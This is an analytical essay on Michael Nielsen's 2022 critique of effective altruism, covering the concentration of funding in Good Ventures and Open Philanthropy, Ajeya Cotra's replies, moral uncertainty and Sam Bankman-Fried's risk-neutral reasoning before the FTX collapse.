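# Michael Nielsen on centralization, power and moral certainty in effective altruism

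## Effective altruism, its main funders and Nielsen's 2022 notes

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical project and a social movement. Its followers use evidence and reason to work out how to do as much good as possible, then choose careers or give money accordingly. Scholars at Oxford University first formalized the idea. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introduction to itself, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. They have paid for malaria nets, campaigned against cages for hens and helped start the field of AI safety research.

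In June 2022 the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen published long notes on why he admires effective altruism (EA) but does not belong to it. He objected, among other things, that EA in practice is too centralized and too closely allied with existing power, and he warned that people sure of their cause can do harm. How much weight those objections deserve depends on what EA is and who funds it.

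### The definition

Seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" (EA) on 3 December 2011, while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, later led the drafting of the Centre's definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) states that definition, which says EA is about using evidence and reason to work out how to "benefit others as much as possible", and acting on the result. Nielsen starts from the same wording.

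The phrase "as much as possible" makes EA a maximizing idea. An effective altruist believes that one charity may help a hundred times as many people as another for the same money, and looks for the best one. Critics often miss that MacAskill's definition covers only getting more good out of the resources a person has already set aside, and not setting aside more. Someone who gives away 1% of their income and chooses the recipient with great care satisfies it. MacAskill also calls the definition "non-normative", meaning that it describes projects people may take up without obliging anyone to do so. When the Centre's circle surveyed leaders of the movement in 2015, 80% said the definition should not require sacrifice.

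MacAskill divides effective altruism into an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project is a field of research into how to do the most good with a given unit of resources. He provisionally defines "good" as wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The practical project is the social movement, in which people use the findings to try to improve the world. A criticism of one project can fail to apply to the other. For example, a badly run charity is little evidence about whether the research question was worth asking.

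Many members have felt a stronger sense of duty than MacAskill's definition of EA includes. In a 2017 opt-in survey of 1,843 members, 56.5% thought of EA as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity. *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism*, an essay from inside the movement, makes the related complaint that MacAskill's definition omits something essential, the members' shared belief that morality matters. So the demanding way of life that Nielsen criticizes is something MacAskill deliberately left out of his definition but most of the survey's respondents would have recognized.

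### The funders

GiveWell is a research organization that looks for health and development programs with strong evidence and a low cost per life saved. Donors large and small follow its advice. GiveWell (2026) reports raising $616 million in its 2025 accounting year and directing $427 million to programs in 32 countries. It expects the directed money to save 86,000 lives.

The largest source of EA money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. A partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures became an independent organization, Open Philanthropy, in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The main reason it gave was that it wanted to work with more donors than Good Ventures alone (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

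Good Ventures supplies most of the money, and Coefficient's staff choose most of the grants. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the staff as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures and reports that they have directed over $7 billion since 2014. In 2025 Open Philanthropy noted that Good Ventures had no employees of its own. Staff investigate and recommend grants, and then one of several legal entities, often the Good Ventures Foundation, awards them.

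The donors help lead the organization that advises them. Tuna chairs both boards listed in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, and Moskovitz sits on both. The couple also hold two of the three seats on the foundation's board, according to Good Ventures' *Governance*. Tuna is a director of GiveWell, whose chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, helps govern Coefficient. The donors sometimes use their authority over the staff's agenda. In 2024, for example, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking.

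The sums are growing. Otis Reid of Coefficient Giving announced in November 2026 that his organization and Good Ventures would put $4.5 billion behind GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028. Of that, $1 billion is for 2026 alone, more than GiveWell raised from all its donors in the 2025 accounting year (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). GiveWell recommends grants for most of the total, and its partners pay the grantees directly. However, GiveWell will receive $2 billion for malaria and make those grants itself.

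When Nielsen wrote, EA had two big grantmakers according to Axios' *Effective altruism* (August 2022): Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, which spent Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and the fund closed. EA may gain new fortunes, which Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects to come from stock-market listings of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

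### Nielsen and the notes

Nielsen began working on quantum computing in 1992 and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. By about 2006 he had moved full time to open science, the attempt to change how scientists share and build on one another's work. He has since been a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a private organization in California that supports science. In Clearer Thinking's *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022), a podcast episode recorded after the notes came out, he recalled that when he approached funders about open science, he had no story that made sense to them, or even to himself. Asked to imagine himself as an effective altruist, he guessed that he would have been much happier and done significantly less good.

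Nielsen describes the notes as quickly written and disorganized. He wrote them to find out why effective altruists' way of thinking felt so foreign to him, and did not aim them at effective altruists. He writes warmly about the people involved. One friend of his gave a kidney to a stranger in 2011. Others give away everything they earn above a threshold of perhaps $30,000 a year, and he thinks it plausible that some have saved dozens of lives. He adds that, as far as he knows, he has never directly saved a life, and that his notes lack a first-hand account of what bed nets and cash transfers do for the people who receive them. He ends by conceding that he has no worked-out alternative, and compares himself to someone who criticizes a diet of ice cream and chocolate bars without providing better food.

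Much of Nielsen's argument depends on a distinction between strong EA, which makes "do the most good you can do" the center of a person's life, and weak EA, which uses the same principle as guidance, for example in giving 1% or 10% or thinking about the effects of one's work. He considers strong EA a poor philosophy of life because a principle with no built-in limit leaves each person to invent exceptions for things like children, friends and dinner. He doesn't object to weak EA, but finds it hard to distinguish from the ordinary wish to live well and do some good. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made much the same point in 2015, when she asked what new moral insight remained without the demand to maximize. Nielsen replies that effective altruists have built institutions around the idea, and that this is valuable and new.

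Effective altruists received the notes warmly, and several praised them as fair. One worried that the notes would get more credit for being courteous than harsher criticisms had received, even where those were at least as sound. Another liked the piece but did not understand the charge that EA is too centralized and too focused on absolute advantage (being the best at a task outright), and asked whether anyone could explain it. The question was reasonable, because Nielsen had made the point only briefly.

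### EA judo and Nielsen's answer

Nielsen calls one way of answering critics "EA judo". Suppose a critic argues that bed nets are a poor use of money because economic growth lifts far more people out of poverty. The effective altruist replies that if growth does more good per dollar, effective altruists should support it, and asks for the evidence. The critic has now accepted the aim of doing the most good and is disputing only the means. EA ends up better informed whichever side is right. *Effective altruism in depth* comes close to making this move official, since it counts anyone trying to find better ways to help others as "contributing to the project".

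Nielsen thinks at least half of the outside criticism he has heard is of this kind. He also thinks most ideologies give their followers fixed answers, whereas effective altruists keep revising theirs, somewhat as scientists do. He admires this trait, which makes the reply possible.

Nielsen encountered this move himself on the podcast. He had argued that people such as Isaac Newton and Alan Turing could not have justified their work in advance by estimating its benefits. His fellow guest, Ajeya Cotra, pointed out that she and Nielsen agreed on how much good Newton and Turing had done. She argued that one could therefore study such cases and build a method that was better "by EA's own lights", without giving up the goal. Nielsen called this a really interesting project to imagine doing and gave no reason why it would fail.

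Nielsen answers more generally in the notes that people who run EA organizations are as open to fashion, power games and bias as anyone else, and that good intentions do not guarantee good decisions about effectiveness. Defenders of communism and of free markets have often said that a failed experiment was never the real thing. Nielsen grants that they sometimes have a point, but he thinks that if the excuse keeps coming up, something is wrong with the principles. He describes a movement that keeps failing in practice as "not really working in principle, either".

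This combines two claims. The first is that more good is better than less, which no number of mismanaged charities could refute. The second is that people who adopt maximizing as their aim, and build institutions around it, will do more good than they otherwise would. The second claim is about how people behave, so experience can count against it. EA judo protects the first claim, but defenders need a separate argument before treating the second as safe.

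MacAskill's own account supports Nielsen here. MacAskill compares defining EA to engineering, in that the task is to make a concept that would improve the world if people widely adopted it, so the results of adopting it are part of the test. Nielsen's reply to Srinivasan supports the same conclusion. If the institutions are what make weak EA distinctive, a defender cannot dismiss their failures as incidental.

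Still, some failures call only for better management. Any fast-growing movement attracts careerists, and Nielsen remarks in a footnote that EA seems to suffer less from aging and decay than many others. A failure counts against the principle when people cause it by following the principle and can fix it only by suspending the principle. The distress Nielsen describes fits this pattern fairly well. Nick Cammarata, a former effective altruist, used to convert the price of dinner into a fraction of a life he could have saved. Julia Wise, an early member, once decided that it would be immoral for her to have children, and was miserable until she changed her mind. She and her husband then fixed their donations in advance and treated the rest of their money as their own, so in effect they stopped maximizing in part of their lives.

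Wise's husband replied to the notes that this was mostly a problem of EA's early years, and that he and Wise had not struggled with it for a decade. Others were less sure, and one pointed out that a person who buys ice cream to prevent burnout is still using the principle to justify the ice cream. Even if the doubters are right, the problem defeats strong EA as a way to live but not MacAskill's definition, which concerns only the resources a person has already set aside for doing good.

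Judging effective altruism also requires an alternative to compare it with, and Nielsen doesn't offer one. He quotes the biblical test of knowing things by their fruits. One reader applied the same test to *ineffective* altruism, listing among its fruits extreme poverty and factory farming, which both persist at enormous scale. I think Nielsen has shown that EA judo is not a general defense, but he has not shown that the principle is at fault in any particular case. To do that, a critic has to trace how following the principle leads to the failure. This is difficult for concentrated funding, because two or three large fortunes could have produced it under almost any philosophy.

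### Where he raises centralization and power

Nielsen wrote little in the notes about centralization, power or moral certainty. In the closing summary, he calls EA in practice "too centralized" in one clause and gives another sentence to its alliance with existing systems of power, which he thinks it does little to question or change. His only reasoning about centralization is in a footnote, where a few lines contrast EA with markets. In the next footnote, he worries that EA organizations mostly have no expiry date and face little competition from better ones. Earlier, in the main text, he reports complaints from libertarians about central decision-making and from people interested in identity politics about powerful white men. He says these complaints have some truth and also significant issues, and moves on. A passage on moral pioneers includes a few sentences of caution about self-righteous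 people who do harm.

Nielsen does not name Open Philanthropy in the notes, although he thanks Alexander Berger, who now sits on both of Coefficient Giving's boards. The fuller discussion took place on the *Clearer Thinking* episode of 20 August 2022, which Spencer Greenberg hosted as a joint search for the sources of disagreement. Nielsen's remarks about "Open Phil" come from that conversation. Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy working on risks from AI, described how the organization makes its choices but said she was not speaking for it.

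## Why Nielsen thinks EA is too centralized, and the replies

Nielsen's argument starts from the idea that prices combine knowledge held by millions of people. Each person has only a small part of it, so no one person knows how a society should use its copper or its nurses. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and a builder who has never heard of the mine switches to plastic pipe. Wages affect careers in a similar way. A town short of nurses has to offer more money, and the people who respond tend to be those who give up least by becoming nurses. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this case for markets in 1945, and Nielsen summarizes it in one sentence in his footnote on centralization.

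Effective altruists can't rely on prices in this way, because few of the things they want done have paying customers. Instead, they rely on a handful of institutions to judge which causes and charities are best. Nielsen thinks this leads people to make similar choices and compounds mistakes, since one bad judgment misdirects everyone who relied on it. He suspects this system allocates resources much less well than a market does. He grants that EA has an advantage over markets because it concentrates on public goods, which markets undersupply because people benefit from them whether or not they pay. He has wondered about a "libertarian EA" that would use markets more and correct their known failures, but he has not worked the idea out.

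### Absolute and comparative advantage

Nielsen adds that EA focuses on absolute advantage, the remark that puzzled a reader of the notes. Comparative advantage, by contrast, belongs to whoever gives up least by doing a task. Suppose Ana and Ben are to fill two jobs, one in AI research and one running a malaria program. Ana would do 6 units of good in research or 5 in malaria, and Ben would do 3 or 1. A recruiter who wants the best researcher hires Ana, and together they do 7 units of good. If they swap jobs, they do 8. Ana should run the malaria program even though she is the better researcher, because she gives up only 1 unit by doing so and Ben would give up 2.

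In a labor market, the malaria program would outbid the research group for Ana, because having her instead of Ben is worth 4 units to the program and only 3 to the group. A published ranking of causes is the same for every reader, so it cannot match people to jobs in this way.

The charge is unfair as a description of the advice effective altruists give. The puzzled reader pointed out that earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, is itself a use of comparative advantage. Cotra said on Clearer Thinking that discussion of careers in EA had come to emphasize personal fit. The part of the charge that remains is about knowledge that no adviser has. Nielsen mentioned the person who looked after the internet's address system for decades, and another who, as he recalled, was the only person working full time on a widely used security library when the Heartbleed bug was found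 in it. Opportunity and unusual skills had put such people where they could do enormous good. As far as he knew, open-source security had never appeared on GiveWell's list. He said he wasn't criticizing GiveWell and meant this as praise for letting many people decide for themselves.

### Markets and people too poor to pay

The same reader raised a more serious objection on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Bed nets and medicines are private goods, which markets supply well to anyone with money, but the families who most need them often have very little. Cotra made a broader version of the point on the podcast, saying that EA has drifted toward those who are shut out of markets, partly in the case of the very poor and entirely in the case of animals and people not yet born.

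Prices reflect what buyers want, weighted by what they can spend. A hen can't buy a larger cage, and if donors buy one for her, the price reflects what the donors want. So Hayek's argument fails when applied to what EA's beneficiaries need. It works better when applied to who should do the work, because workers know more than any funder about their own skills and opportunities. The objection therefore doesn't defeat Nielsen's argument as he clarified it to Cotra. He said he was mostly talking about how people decide to spend their lives, and that decentralized need not mean market-based.

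Another reader suggested combining the two approaches. Charities would keep buying nets in bulk, where collective organization is efficient, and donors would also give a substantial share through GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. Cash gives those households the purchasing power that the price argument depends on, but it doesn't help hens.

### Ten people and one adviser

As evidence that effective altruists' choices bunch together, Nielsen described a change in the people he met. A few years earlier, they had often worked on cash transfers or spent time on programs in Africa. By 2022 they were much more likely to tell him they worked on AI safety. He called this fashion, and said it happens when a few organizations can set the agenda. He then argued, half joking, that one of the two choices must have been a mistake. If AI safety was the most important cause all along, a less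 centralized movement might have put more people onto it sooner.

Cotra replied that people who move from cause A to cause B tend to believe that B was better all along. But she denied that there is a single best cause. Causes have diminishing returns (each extra person or dollar achieves less than the one before), so a large movement should spread its people over a portfolio of causes. Someone can then move from poverty to AI safety without either choice having been wrong. Nielsen said he was not sure what an optimal portfolio meant. Greenberg, the host, said EA might also have shifted because it got better at choosing causes. Nielsen's observation doesn't show which explanation is right, since fashion, learning and rapid progress in AI would each have produced the same change in the people he met.

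An invented example, neither Nielsen's nor Cotra's, shows what Nielsen's argument depends on. Ten people want to work on the most important problem. They can all follow one adviser, who has a 70% chance of picking the right problem, or they can choose independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average, 7 people work on the right problem if they follow the adviser, and 6 do if they choose independently. But if they all follow the adviser, there is a 30% chance that nobody works on the right problem. If they choose independently, that chance is 0.4 to the power of ten, or about 0.01%.

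If every correct choice adds the same amount of good, following the adviser still does more good on average. The average of 7 already includes the 30% chance of total failure. Nielsen's argument therefore needs another premise, and diminishing returns would be enough. If the right problem has useful work for only five people, following the adviser fills 3.5 of the five places on average, while choosing independently fills about 4.8. Choosing independently fills more places on average as long as the problem has room for eight or fewer of the ten people.

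A sensible adviser would divide the ten people among several problems, which is Cotra's portfolio approach. Open Philanthropy did something like this when it split its giving among people alive today, animals and the long-term future. A portfolio protects against misjudging which cause on the list is best, but not against leaving a good cause off the list.

Nielsen himself relied on a different premise, that a few successes are large enough to outweigh everything else. He expected most independent choosers to be wrong, and thought the typical one might do worse than under central direction, but he thought a few outliers would more than make up for it. If each independent chooser in the example also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding something that no adviser would have listed and that is worth a thousand ordinary successes, the ten can expect 16 units of good, against 7 for those who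 follow the adviser.

These calculations overstate the benefit of independent decisions, because effective altruists read the same books and know the same people, so their mistakes would overlap. The example also assumes that a wrong choice does no harm. MacAskill (2023) raises the "unilateralist's curse" in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*. When several people could each launch a risky project, the most optimistic person goes ahead, even if the project is a bad idea overall. If each of ten people has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them launches it. The case for leaving decisions to individuals is strongest where their mistakes would do little harm.

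### Projects A and B

Nielsen worries less about centralization through ideas than about centralization through money, because people can easily reject an idea but can lose their project if they reject a funder. He described talking to frustrated people close to EA who believed they could get money for project A, but thought project B was a better use of their talents and knew that no EA funder would pay for it. The funders seemed to them to be claiming to know better than they did how they could do the most good. Nielsen sympathized, but said that in some cases the funders might well be right.

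Cotra called this a legitimate challenge. She said Open Philanthropy supplied an "uncomfortably large fraction" of the funding and constantly had to weigh its own view against the judgment of applicants who shared its values. If a thoughtful, long-standing member of the community proposed something that looked ill-conceived, staff might refuse, fund it without conditions, fund it while arguing for a different plan, or ask to see particular results within a couple of years.

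The funders had firm views about which causes to support and made almost no grants outside a fixed list, but they had much looser views about how grantees should work day to day. An applicant with an unusual approach to a listed cause therefore had some chance of getting project B funded. Nielsen's argument applies most directly to applicants whose project B fell outside the list, since they had almost no chance.

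Cotra disputed that the community had chosen this arrangement. A few very rich people, Tuna and Moskovitz and later Bankman-Fried, took up EA's way of thinking and hired staff they trusted to help give their money away. The institutions they set up then came to dominate EA's culture. Her remedy was more funders with slightly different perspectives. She compared applicants to startup founders, who also have to find an investor who likes their idea, but said EA had very few funders. Nielsen observed that startups can approach thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of individual investors.

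I find Cotra's history convincing about who is to blame. It also implies that the problem is harder to fix, because a community can't get another billionaire donor just by deciding to have one. But a dominant funder's mistakes compound in the same way regardless of who set it up.

### How centralized EA was in 2023

MacAskill estimated in 2023 that Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of the money for EA movement-building, such as conferences, student groups and career advice. The figure doesn't cover other EA giving, and it is approximate because he took it from a chart of known funding between 2012 and 2023 and subtracted the share of the defunct FTX Future Fund. Anyone who wanted $1 million a year or more for a movement-building project probably had to get it from Open Philanthropy.

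In other respects he found EA loosely organized. It has no chief executive or membership rules, and anyone can put "effective altruism" in the name of a new project. He judged it about as centralized as religious groups he considered fairly decentralized, such as Protestantism and Buddhism. Yet the 17 people he listed as senior figures, himself included, had all worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed most movement-building work.

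MacAskill called this the worst of both worlds, because many people saw EA as a single body but it lacked the tight coordination of one. He leaned toward decentralizing, mainly because he doubted that anyone could centralize EA much further. He also feared that the founders' beliefs would become orthodoxy. He remained very unsure, and one of his points for centralization starts from a fact Nielsen also uses, that charities have no price mechanism. Nielsen concludes that EA is missing something valuable. MacAskill replies that the usual economic case for competition depends on prices, so it does not apply neatly to charities.

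He did think competition could improve EA organizations, and he gave examples that bear on Nielsen's complaint that they face little of it and have no expiry date. Unlike a firm, which closes when its customers leave, a charity can carry on for as long as one donor is satisfied. Emma Abele and James Aung started the Global Challenges Project because they thought the Centre for Effective Altruism was doing a poor job with some student groups. The founders of Probably Good set it up partly to compete with 80,000 Hours, EA's main source of career advice. Both newcomers received support from Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, which had a large say in who could compete.

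In *What is effective altruism?*, Plant (2023) describes EA as a monopsony, a market with one big buyer. He estimated that Open Philanthropy had roughly 60% of EA's purchasing power, using figures he knew were out of date. Sellers in such a market concentrate on what the big buyer wants and have little reason to develop anything else.

One proposed remedy for centralization, which MacAskill favors, is regranting, in which a large funder gives money to other people to give away. Plant compares this to a rich landowner who gives his friends money to spend at the farmers' market. If they buy what he would have bought, nothing changes, and if they buy other things, he will think it was a bad idea. Plant's second point is too pessimistic, because a funder that expects to be wrong fairly often has good reason to pay for choices it disagrees with, though it has to commit to this before seeing the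 choices.

### Work that nobody can value in advance

Nielsen's appeal to outliers depends on advisers being unable to recognize them beforehand. His reason involves a limit of expected value calculations, which multiply each possible outcome's value by its probability and add the results. For example, a program with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving none has an expected value of 100 lives. To do this calculation, a funder has to list the possible outcomes. Nielsen has some sympathy for such calculations when a project has a clear goal, but he thinks nobody had conceived of most of what has mattered most in history before it happened.

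Nielsen calls work illegible when nobody can explain its purpose or value at the start. An effective altruist assessing Newton in the 1660s would have found a theologian and alchemist with no project that made sense to an outsider, and could not have put a probability on the Industrial Revolution. In 1935 Turing was working on the logical foundations of mathematics, and he could not have estimated the value of a theory of computation before he had the idea of a computer. Even a carefully planned project may matter most for an unplanned reason. Nielsen suggests that the main effect of CERN, the European physics laboratory, may have been the World Wide Web.

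Cotra agreed that hardly any of history's most valuable work came from someone calculating its expected value. But she said that Open Philanthropy did far fewer such calculations than she had expected when she joined, because they were hard and often not worth the trouble. Staff used very simple arithmetic to guide their choice of causes, noting for example that animals far outnumber people and may be much cheaper to help. For individual grants, they mostly asked what any investor would, such as whether the applicant was qualified, had a vision for the project and managed people well.

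This answers the charge that grantmakers trust spurious calculations. It doesn't resolve Newton's case, because Open Philanthropy uses calculations when it chooses its causes, and his work would have fit none of them. Nielsen's argument also has a weakness, which is that people remember Newton and Turing because their hunches succeeded. Nielsen admits that most hunches fail, and without a count of the failures, his examples cannot show that backing hunches does more good than backing plans.

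Cotra then asked what rule a funder should use instead. Nielsen said he didn't know and had never been a funder. When she asked what he would do with $10 billion, he called it a wonderful question that he had not thought much about.

Two months later, Nielsen offered a partial answer for science funders. Marginal Revolution's *A Vision of Metascience* (2022) quotes an essay in which he and Kanjun Qiu propose "fund-by-variance". Suppose four reviewers score one proposal 7, 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 10, 2 and 2. A funder who goes by the average picks the first, by 7 to 6. Nielsen and Qiu suggest considering the second, because disagreement may indicate a modest chance of enormous success. They add that funding what everybody likes achieves little, since somebody else will surely fund it.

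That last reason fails for a funder in Open Philanthropy's position. If one organization supplies 70% of a field's money, there may be nobody else to fund the proposals that everybody likes. A proposal's scores can also vary widely because two panelists like a bad idea. Nintil's reply to the essay, *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience*, points out that experiments comparing ways of funding science are hard to run. If a rule is meant to find one researcher like Turing per generation, a funder could wait decades to learn whether it works.

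A case from Nielsen and Qiu's essay supports Cotra's remedy of more funders. In 2007 and 2008 the psychologist Brian Nosek sent the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health several proposals containing many of the ideas behind what became the Center for Open Science, which has since helped make psychology's findings more reliable. The agencies rejected them all. Nosek stopped applying for such grants and paid for his lab mostly with speaking fees. In 2012 his group's work attracted some press attention, and the foundation of the billionaire John Arnold and his wife Laura got in touch and eventually gave $5.25 million. Nosek needed a funder with different tastes, and the Arnolds could back him without first finding a better formula for judging proposals.

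## Power, moral conviction and the risk of doing harm

Nielsen thinks people can be as inventive in morality as in science. His main example is Zell Kravinsky, an American real estate investor who gave away almost all of a $45 million fortune and lived on about $60,000 a year. Kravinsky still felt he had not done enough, so he gave a kidney to a stranger. He had read that about 1 donor in 4,000 dies from the operation. He reasoned that if he refused to take that risk for someone who needed a kidney, he would be valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's.

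Somebody had to imagine this act before anybody could copy it. Nielsen calls such people moral pioneers, and counts the abolitionists, the suffragettes and Martin Luther King among them. Pioneers can be useful even when they are wrong. Nielsen isn't sure he agrees about animal rights with the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of EA, but he values Singer's attempt because it gives other people a way of living to consider. He credits EA with encouraging many such attempts, for example by asking how much the life of someone a million years from now should count.

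Nielsen draws on Hannah Arendt's account of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, for an example of the dark side of moral invention. Arendt argued that genocide was a new kind of crime and not just murder on a larger scale. She thought that once people have committed a new crime, others are more likely to repeat it, whatever the punishment, and in that sense the Nazis were pioneers too. Nielsen calls the example "overly dramatic", partly because he finds it hard to believe that the originators of Nazi ideas didn't know they were evil. He thinks followers of any ideology should worry about a more everyday case, in which self-righteous people do harm while acting for what they "know" is a good cause.

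The everyday case is more relevant to EA because sincerity doesn't protect against it. A sincere person who is mistaken does more damage the more convinced they are. In a footnote, Nielsen describes many new members of EA as a little self-righteous and overconfident, but adds that environmentalism, cryptocurrency and most religions have the same problem. He also warns that a growing movement may attract "charismatic scoundrels", though he doubts that EA is worse than other movements in this respect.

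### Goods that do not add up

Nielsen's objection to utilitarianism suggests one way sincere people go wrong, although he doesn't make the connection himself. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, and a total needs a common unit. Nielsen thinks no such unit exists, because there are many different goods that no single scale can measure, and more of one doesn't replace another. In his view, calculation is therefore a convenience for making tradeoffs and a source of suggestive arguments, but it can't be the foundation of morality. He spends about a paragraph on this and says he is far from expert on the subject.

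Suppose a man cheats a friend and spends the money on bed nets. If all goods can be measured on one scale, a large enough gain from the nets cancels the friend's loss, and the man has nothing left to answer for. If goods differ in kind and can't all be measured that way, the friend has still lost something that the gain from the nets doesn't replace.

One reader asked why the good should be impossible to measure just because it is complicated. A funder with a fixed budget also has to choose between nets and hens, and its choice implies a rate of exchange between them. Nielsen can accept this, since he allows the calculation as a tool. He objects when people use a rate of exchange so often that they come to believe it describes what goods are.

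On Clearer Thinking, Cotra gave an example of how that can happen. She said she had many values and was only partly utilitarian. She wanted to be a good daughter but had never wanted to maximize her parents' approval, whereas to her utilitarian side each further life saved mattered as much as the one before. That side was also closely tied to her verbal reasoning, which gave it "a bit of a leg up" over the others. A person like this can believe in plural goods and still keep favoring the one with the best arguments.

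### The charge about power

Nielsen barely argues for his charge that EA is "too allied with existing systems of power". He names no alliance and doesn't say what EA should have challenged. He comes closest to an argument when he passes on a complaint from people interested in identity politics, who also told him that EA organizations favor technocratic capitalism and the status quo.

Anyone defending the charge needs evidence from elsewhere, and that evidence is mixed. In a January 2022 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried said he was funding Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Washington to spend more on preparing for pandemics. His brother was heavily involved in the group. It was trying to change government policy, so it was not simply defending the status quo, but it relied on a billionaire's money to be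 heard.

A reader on the EA Forum later complained about a larger case, MacAskill's role as a go-between when Bankman-Fried considered putting up to $15 billion into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The reader knew of no thorough debate among effective altruists about whether this was a good idea. Another reader replied that some decisions have to be quick, and that twenty smart advisers may do as well as a whole community. I think the charge about power is most convincing here. Effective altruists often want to change the world a great deal, but a few rich people and their advisers can decide how without asking anyone else.

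### How effective altruists guard against moral certainty

Effective altruists were writing about moral overconfidence long before Nielsen's notes. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill* describes MacAskill's research as focused on how to act under moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral theory is correct. Someone who takes this doubt seriously gives each plausible theory a probability and avoids acts that any of them would condemn as a grave wrong. In a later interview, MacAskill put his confidence in utilitarianism at around 3%. He assigned large probabilities to no moral view being correct and to views nobody has thought of yet.

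One reader thought the 3% was less reassuring than it sounded. MacAskill split his confidence in the moral theories people have proposed about evenly between consequentialism, which judges acts only by their outcomes, and its rivals. Consequentialists who reject utilitarianism can still maximize dangerously, because they disagree with utilitarians only about what to maximize.

How a person combines moral theories matters too. Suppose I am 90% confident in a theory on which a project is wrong and worth minus 1,000 units, and 10% confident in one on which it is worth a million. The project's expected value is 99,100 units, so if I decide by expected value, I go ahead with something I think is probably wrong. Moral uncertainty guards against this only if people also limit how much any single theory can influence the decision.

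Open Philanthropy set such a limit for its grants, called worldview diversification. It gave a substantial budget to each of several moral outlooks so that, for example, it wouldn't spend all its money on farmed animals instead of people just because there are so many animals. This guards against moral certainty in giving money away, but it doesn't cover how a donor earns the money.

Many effective altruists also refuse to follow their premises to the end. A reader of the notes mentioned "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. However unlikely the promise, a big enough benefit makes handing over the wallet the better bet, yet hardly anyone would do it. Cotra has compared such reasoning to a train to "crazy town", which most passengers leave at some earlier stop. The reader argued that critics mistake effective altruists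 for purists. That is fair to most of them, but their reluctance doesn't restrain someone who does follow the reasoning to its end.

The same reader disputed the history behind Nielsen's warning. Martin Heidegger, who supported the Nazis, had little interest in strict systems of ethics, while Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap, whose kind of philosophy was closer to EA's, despised the Nazis from the beginning. The reader added that consistent thinkers have occasionally started atrocities, but that ordinary people and fanatics with no coherent vision have carried them out. In the reader's view, the Nazis' fault was being "very very badly wrong", and the remedy is to find more reliable ways of being right.

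This is a good answer to the Arendt passage, which Nielsen had already partly withdrawn, but it doesn't answer his everyday case, in which people need only be confident and mistaken to do harm. Another reader supplied a better historical example. Someone had argued that effective altruists should accept being stressed and unhappy because humanity is at a turning point, just as nobody expects to relax during a bear attack. The reader replied that communists had also believed they lived at the hinge of history, and had used that belief to justify terrible destruction.

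Caution can also do harm. The reader who blamed ineffective altruism for extreme poverty and factory farming argued that people who give by intuition systematically overlook distant suffering. Abolitionists also acted in what they "knew" was a good cause, and slavery would have lasted longer if they had listened to neighbors who told them to doubt themselves. Nielsen offers no way to tell a pioneer from a zealot in advance. I think part of the answer is to ask who would be harmed if the pioneer were wrong. Kravinsky, for example, risked his own life.

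### FTX and the repeated bet

Nielsen (2022) released the notes on 2 June, and FTX collapsed five months later. The exchange had passed customers' deposits to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Tragedy of SBF* that Bankman-Fried's friend Adam Yedidia testified at the trial about confronting him over $8 billion in missing deposits during a tennis match. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

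Nielsen's list of his own writing, *Untitled working project*, includes notes on religion (December 2022) and on commandments to live by (January 2023), but no title about FTX. Other people have used FTX's collapse as evidence against EA, and their arguments should not be attributed to him.

Most of the evidence about Bankman-Fried's philosophy comes from the January 2022 interview, in which he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, meaning a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging a gamble only by its expected value. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then offered him a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

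Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, which a risk-neutral player counts as a gain. But anything survives only if all ten rounds go well, and the chance of that is 0.51 to the power of ten, or about 0.12%. The expected value rises because roughly one case in 840 leaves 1,024 Earths, and all the others leave none. Further rounds raise the expected value without limit and push the chance of survival toward zero.

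Cowen suggested that this would "St. Petersburg paradox" humanity into nonexistence, referring to a puzzle about a coin game that has infinite expected value but that nobody would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

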